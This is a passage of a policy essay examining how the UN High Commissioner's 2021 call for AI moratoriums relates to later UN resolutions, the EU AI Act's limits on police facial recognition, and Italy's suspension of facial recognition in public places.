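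The three opponents in committee were the United States, Argentina and Paraguay, according to C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Expands Global Censorship*. C-Fam is a conservative advocacy group that itself opposed the resolution, mainly because of its language on disinformation. C-Fam quotes an American diplomat who objected to a "centralized globalized model" of AI regulation and to "broad undefined commitments to international frameworks". The United States and Argentina had both sponsored the 2024 resolution that asks states to refrain from or cease using some AI, so they seem to have become more opposed to international AI commitments after changes of policy in Washington and, perhaps, Buenos Aires.

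But the American vote is weaker evidence about AI than it appears. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States also opposed resolutions on people with albinism, violence against women migrant workers, and terrorism and human rights on the morning of the same day. It read out a nearly identical statement each time, calling them "performative and wasteful of UN resources". The US mission later said that its votes against texts it had declined to negotiate "did not signal an argument over the merits of certain noble causes" (*U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions*, 2025, reposted by the advocacy website Human Rights Voices). The AI complaint that C-Fam quotes was specific and presumably sincere, but the United States might well have voted no without it.

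India's delegate, Mangalanandan (2025), supported the text in *Explanation of Position on the resolution "Promotion and protection of human rights"*, but had reservations about its condemnation of internet shutdowns and its description of the digital divide in racial and ethnic terms. She also wanted more accountability for technology companies. She did not object to anything on AI. Since India was willing to object to individual phrases, it could probably accept the rest.

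The UN Human Rights Council in Geneva maintained its consensus, adopting a new version of its technology resolution, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), without a vote on 7 July. The United States was not one of the Council's 47 members that year, so it could not have voted against the resolution.

### What the wording requires of states

None of these resolutions is legally binding. When the Assembly "calls upon" or "encourages" governments, it is making a recommendation, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty.

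The Assembly's formula adds almost nothing to governments' existing duties on AI that cannot operate lawfully, because states must already respect the rights in the treaties they have joined, with or without AI. The reference to "undue risks" goes further, since it calls for restraint before anyone has shown a violation. But the Assembly did not list the systems it had in mind, appoint anyone to judge them or ask governments to report on what they had stopped using, so its formula had the same weakness as Bachelet's call.

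The formula is still useful to campaigners, who can tell a government that it has agreed in principle that some AI should not be in use. It is also "previously agreed language", which negotiators can reuse when they cannot agree on anything new. But a government could have supported all of these resolutions without switching off any AI system. Bachelet had asked for express prohibitions, while the General Assembly, in resolution 78/213, asked states only "to consider" legislation.

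## The call and the EU AI Act's rules on biometric surveillance

The European Union was already working on binding legislation when Bachelet made her call. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act that would prohibit police from identifying people in real time in public places, with exceptions. Members of the European Parliament had begun pushing for a stricter ban before Bachelet spoke, and some of them later cited her. They conceded much of what they wanted on live identification to national governments, and the version adopted in 2024 has much the same structure as the Commission's proposal.

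Legislation leaves dated drafts, recorded votes and transcripts. If a provision appeared in a draft before Bachelet's call, the call was not its origin, and the transcripts show who mentioned her. These records cannot show what changed a politician's mind in private, and an MEP who quotes the UN may only be looking for support for a view they already hold.

### The EU's positions before September 2021

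The Commission's proposal had three exceptions, which let police use real-time identification to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life; and to find suspects in serious crimes.

The EU's data protection authorities thought these exceptions could make the prohibition almost meaningless. On 18 June 2021, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued *Joint Opinion 5/2021*. It called for a general ban on automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context".

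They pointed out that a system looking for a few suspects has to scan everyone who passes. They also expected that enough suspects would almost always be at large to justify running the cameras continuously. They offered no evidence for this prediction about how police and judges would behave, but it identifies the weakest point in the Commission's design. They also saw little reason to treat real-time identification as uniquely dangerous. A mass system can identify thousands of people within hours, and later searches of recorded footage can deter protesters too. They thought the intrusion was no smaller when a private security firm ran the cameras.

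The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights published her report three months later and cited both documents. She welcomed recent efforts to limit or ban real-time recognition and gave the Commission's proposal as one example. She relied more heavily on the joint opinion. Her warning that remote recognition has "a direct negative effect on the exercise of" free expression, assembly and movement closely follows its wording. She also cited it to support her proposed ban on sorting people into clusters on discriminatory grounds.

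The clearest documented influence therefore runs from the EU to the UN human rights office. Bachelet knew that the regulators' main demand was a general ban on recognition in public spaces, but she recommended a moratorium instead, so she probably chose the milder measure deliberately.

### Parliament's resolution of October 2021

On 6 October 2021, three weeks after Bachelet's call, the European Parliament adopted *Artificial intelligence in criminal law* (2021), a non-binding resolution on the use of AI by police and courts. The vote was 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions. Parliament asked the Commission to ban any police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces. It also called for a permanent ban on recognising people in those spaces by gait, voice and other features.

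Parliament treated police facial recognition separately and asked for a moratorium on it. Under the resolution, police should stop using the technology to identify anyone except victims of crime until

- the technical standards fully comply with fundamental rights,
- the results are free of bias and discrimination,
- the law provides strict safeguards and democratic control, and
- there is empirical evidence that the technology is necessary and proportionate.

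Most of this closely resembles Bachelet's biometric moratorium. The demand for empirical evidence is more explicit than anything in her list of conditions, because it would make police prove that they need the technology at all. Parliament's moratorium also applies outside public spaces, though only to law enforcement.

The text predates Bachelet's call, so the resemblance does not come from it. Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities* reported that Parliament's civil liberties committee backed the text by 36 votes to 24 on 29 June. The committee sent its report to the full Parliament on 13 July. At most, Bachelet helped the text's supporters to defend it.

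Members of the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that was Parliament's largest, had tabled amendments to delete the call for a ban. Twenty-five MEPs responded with an open letter dated 4 October, which the German Pirate Party member Patrick Breyer published as *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (2021). They cited the EDPB and EDPS first, then the campaigners who wanted a global ban, and then Bachelet, with a link to her report. The signatories included Petar Vitanov, the Bulgarian socialist who had drafted the resolution, and Brando Benifei, who was leading Parliament's work on the AI Act.

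However, the letter misrepresents what she wrote. It says she referred to a "lack of compliance with privacy and data protection standards", accuracy problems and discriminatory impacts, as though these were her findings about the technology. In her report, resolving these problems is a condition that authorities must meet before the moratorium can end, and the words "lack of compliance" do not appear in the final text. The letter also omits her call for a moratorium, which would have been awkward to include in an appeal for a ban.

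Vitanov mentioned Bachelet once in the debate that evening, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021). He said that AI systems were known to produce discriminatory results and that MEPs had heard this from the High Commissioner "just a couple of weeks ago". He did not mention the ban or moratoriums she had called for, and no other speaker referred to her. The resolution does not cite her either.

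Opponents of the ban were mostly worried that it would limit what the police could do. Tom Vandenkendelaere, speaking for the EPP, said it was "too easy to argue for moratoria or bans" without considering the problems officers face. He wanted lawmakers to judge each use on its necessity and proportionality.

Supporters of police technology gave examples that were weaker than they sounded. Ylva Johansson, the EU commissioner for home affairs, described how Dutch police had quickly caught the suspected killers of the journalist Peter R. de Vries, but the police had traced a car from part of its number plate, which has little to do with recognising faces. Fabienne Keller, a French liberal, gave a better example when she said that facial recognition had helped investigators find suspects in the Paris attacks of November 2015. This supports using the technology to investigate a crime that has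 already happened, but not to scan crowds live.

The letter's signatories said that real-time biometric surveillance had never prevented a terrorist attack, and that false alarms would far outnumber correct ones. The second claim holds when wanted people are rare. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people in a station, ten of whom are wanted, and wrongly flag one innocent person in a thousand. Police would get about 100 false alerts and at most ten correct ones. Johansson replied that an expert must confirm each match before anyone acts on it. That should prevent many wrongful arrests, but the cameras would still scan everyone in the station.

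Parliament rejected the attempt to delete the ban by 403 votes to 259, with 30 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic moment*. *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021) reports that all but seven EPP members opposed the resolution in the final vote, while the socialists, liberals and Greens all supported it. Such disciplined voting suggests that the groups had settled their positions over more than a year of negotiations, and that the UN report, published three weeks earlier, made little difference.

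### The negotiations of 2023

Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act itself on 14 June 2023. Its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists a prohibition on real-time biometric identification in public that has no exceptions and is not limited to the police. Only law enforcement could have searched recorded footage, and only for serious crimes and with a judge's permission. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023) reported in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* that MEPs again defeated an EPP amendment, which would have allowed live identification to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and catch wanted criminals. The position also included a prohibition on exports, which Amnesty International (2023) urged Parliament's negotiators to defend.

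Parliament was now asking for more than Bachelet had on live identification. It still had to agree with the member states' governments, several of which wanted exceptions for their police.

Bachelet's successor, Volker Türk, wrote to the European Union about the Act on 8 November 2023. That week Parliament was considering whether to accept limited live identification in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *UN rights chief*. In his *Open letter to European Union highlights issues with AI Act* (2023), Türk welcomed Parliament's "strong position" and said that using facial recognition to scan crowds or protests was indiscriminate and posed an unacceptable risk. He supported bans on AI that infers emotions, predicts whether an individual will commit a crime, or collects face images indiscriminately to build databases. He opposed the governments' proposal to exempt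 national security from the Act.

Türk did not mention Bachelet's moratorium. He moved closer to the campaigners' position by calling for bans on emotion recognition and crime prediction, which she had not asked for by name. But he supported "strictly limiting, or prohibiting as appropriate" highly intrusive surveillance, a phrase that leaves some room for exceptions.

Campaigners used the letter at once. The European Network Against Racism (ENAR) cited it in *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) and urged governments to accept a full ban on remote biometric identification in public. On 8 December, during the final talks, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, reminded negotiators in *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) that the High Commissioner backed Parliament's prohibitions.

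Türk's letter did not save the ban he had welcomed. The negotiators reached a deal that day that let police use live identification in certain cases. Agence Europe reported that the governments had obtained these exceptions even though the ban was a key issue for Parliament. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran pointed out in *Political agreement on AI Act* that they resembled the exceptions in the Commission's original proposal, which Parliament had removed in June.

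Parliament did win other prohibitions that the Commission had not proposed, including bans on the indiscriminate collection of face images and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Türk supported both, but he wrote five months after Parliament had adopted them. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic account of the Act, credits the EDPS, the EDPB and groups such as EDRi and Access Now with defending fundamental rights. All four had called for strong restrictions on biometric surveillance before Bachelet published her report.

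### Article 5 and Bachelet's moratorium

The prohibitions are in Article 5 of the Act. Police may use live identification in public only if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people,
- the prevention of an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack, or
- the search for a suspect in one of sixteen types of serious crime that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

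Parliament and the governments narrowed the last exception somewhat from the Commission's proposal, which had a three-year threshold and a longer list of crimes. Police also need permission from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

| Issue | Bachelet's 2021 recommendations | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public | Suspend until the authorities meet set conditions | Prohibited, with three exceptions |
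| Later searches of footage from public places | Suspend on the same terms | Allowed as a high-risk use, with safeguards |
| Private users | The moratorium's wording covers all use in public spaces, but its conditions address the authorities | Outside the live identification ban |
| Sale | Suspend for high-risk AI until adequate safeguards exist | Allowed for live identification systems |
| Exports | Robust controls on surveillance technology | No export ban |

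Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, called the result "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Access Now replied in *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* that it was a guidebook for using the technology. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of campaign groups, complained in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that the EU was setting conditions for most biometric mass surveillance instead of banning it. This complaint describes the exceptions fairly, but the Act does not itself authorise any police force to use them. A member state must first pass its own law, and without one its police cannot use live identification in public for law enforcement.

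Article 5 is looser than Bachelet's proposed moratorium in some respects and stricter in others. Her moratorium would initially have stopped every use of live identification, including a search for an abducted child, but police could have resumed once they had met her conditions. The Act lets police search for that child as soon as national law and a judge allow it. It bans them from using live identification to catch shoplifters, however accurate the software becomes, unless the EU changes the law.

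The Act limits biometric identification less strictly in recorded footage than in live footage. Police need permission to search for a known suspect or convicted offender, but not for the initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. According to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*, the December deal had limited these searches to serious crimes. The adopted text refers only to "a criminal offence", though it forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. The EDPB and EDPS had warned about this gap between live and recorded identification.

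In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban events such as Budapest Pride and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Joining a banned march is not one of the serious crimes for which Article 5 permits live identification, but the rules on recorded images are much less clear. In 2020 Bachelet had asked states to rule out using facial recognition to identify peaceful marchers.

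The European Union's *Article 5* (2024) prohibits only "the use" of live identification systems, but it prohibits both using and putting on the market software that deduces people's race or political opinions from biometric data. A European company can therefore sell live identification systems at home and abroad. A separate EU regulation, adopted in May 2021, controls exports of some surveillance technology, which is closer to what Bachelet recommended than an export ban would have been. Shops and stadiums that scan faces fall under the EU's general data protection law, which restricts the use of biometric data but allows it in some circumstances, such as with explicit consent.

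Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 5 prohibited practices deployer guide*. In 2026 the EU provisionally agreed to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including biometric ones, Biometric Update reported. This delays the safeguards for searches of recorded footage but not the ban on live identification. Police who search recordings in the meantime must still follow data protection law, but Bachelet had wanted them to wait for the safeguards.

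### Italy's moratorium

Of all states, Italy came closest to doing what Bachelet asked. In December 2021, less than three months after her call, its parliament passed Law 205, which suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition in public places. The suspension applied to public authorities and private companies, and was to last until parliament passed specific rules or until the end of 2023, whichever came first. In 2023 parliament moved the deadline to the end of 2025. It is unclear whether parliament has extended it again, so the moratorium may have lapsed.

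The law has a large exception that lets police use facial recognition to prevent and prosecute crime if Italy's data protection authority approves. Courts and prosecutors do not need its approval when they carry out their judicial functions. In practice the moratorium mainly restrains town councils and businesses, whereas Article 5 restricts the police and leaves businesses to data protection law. Bachelet was most concerned about state authorities and described at length their power to track people in public. The Italian suspension also ends on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has first shown that the technology is accurate and fair, as she would have required.

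Nothing appears to link the Italian law to the UN call, and the law's origins predate the call. Filippo Sensi, a member of the lower house, introduced a bill for a similar suspension in April 2021. That month the data protection authority published its objections to a live facial recognition system that the Italian police wanted to use, saying the system had no adequate legal basis and could lead to mass surveillance.
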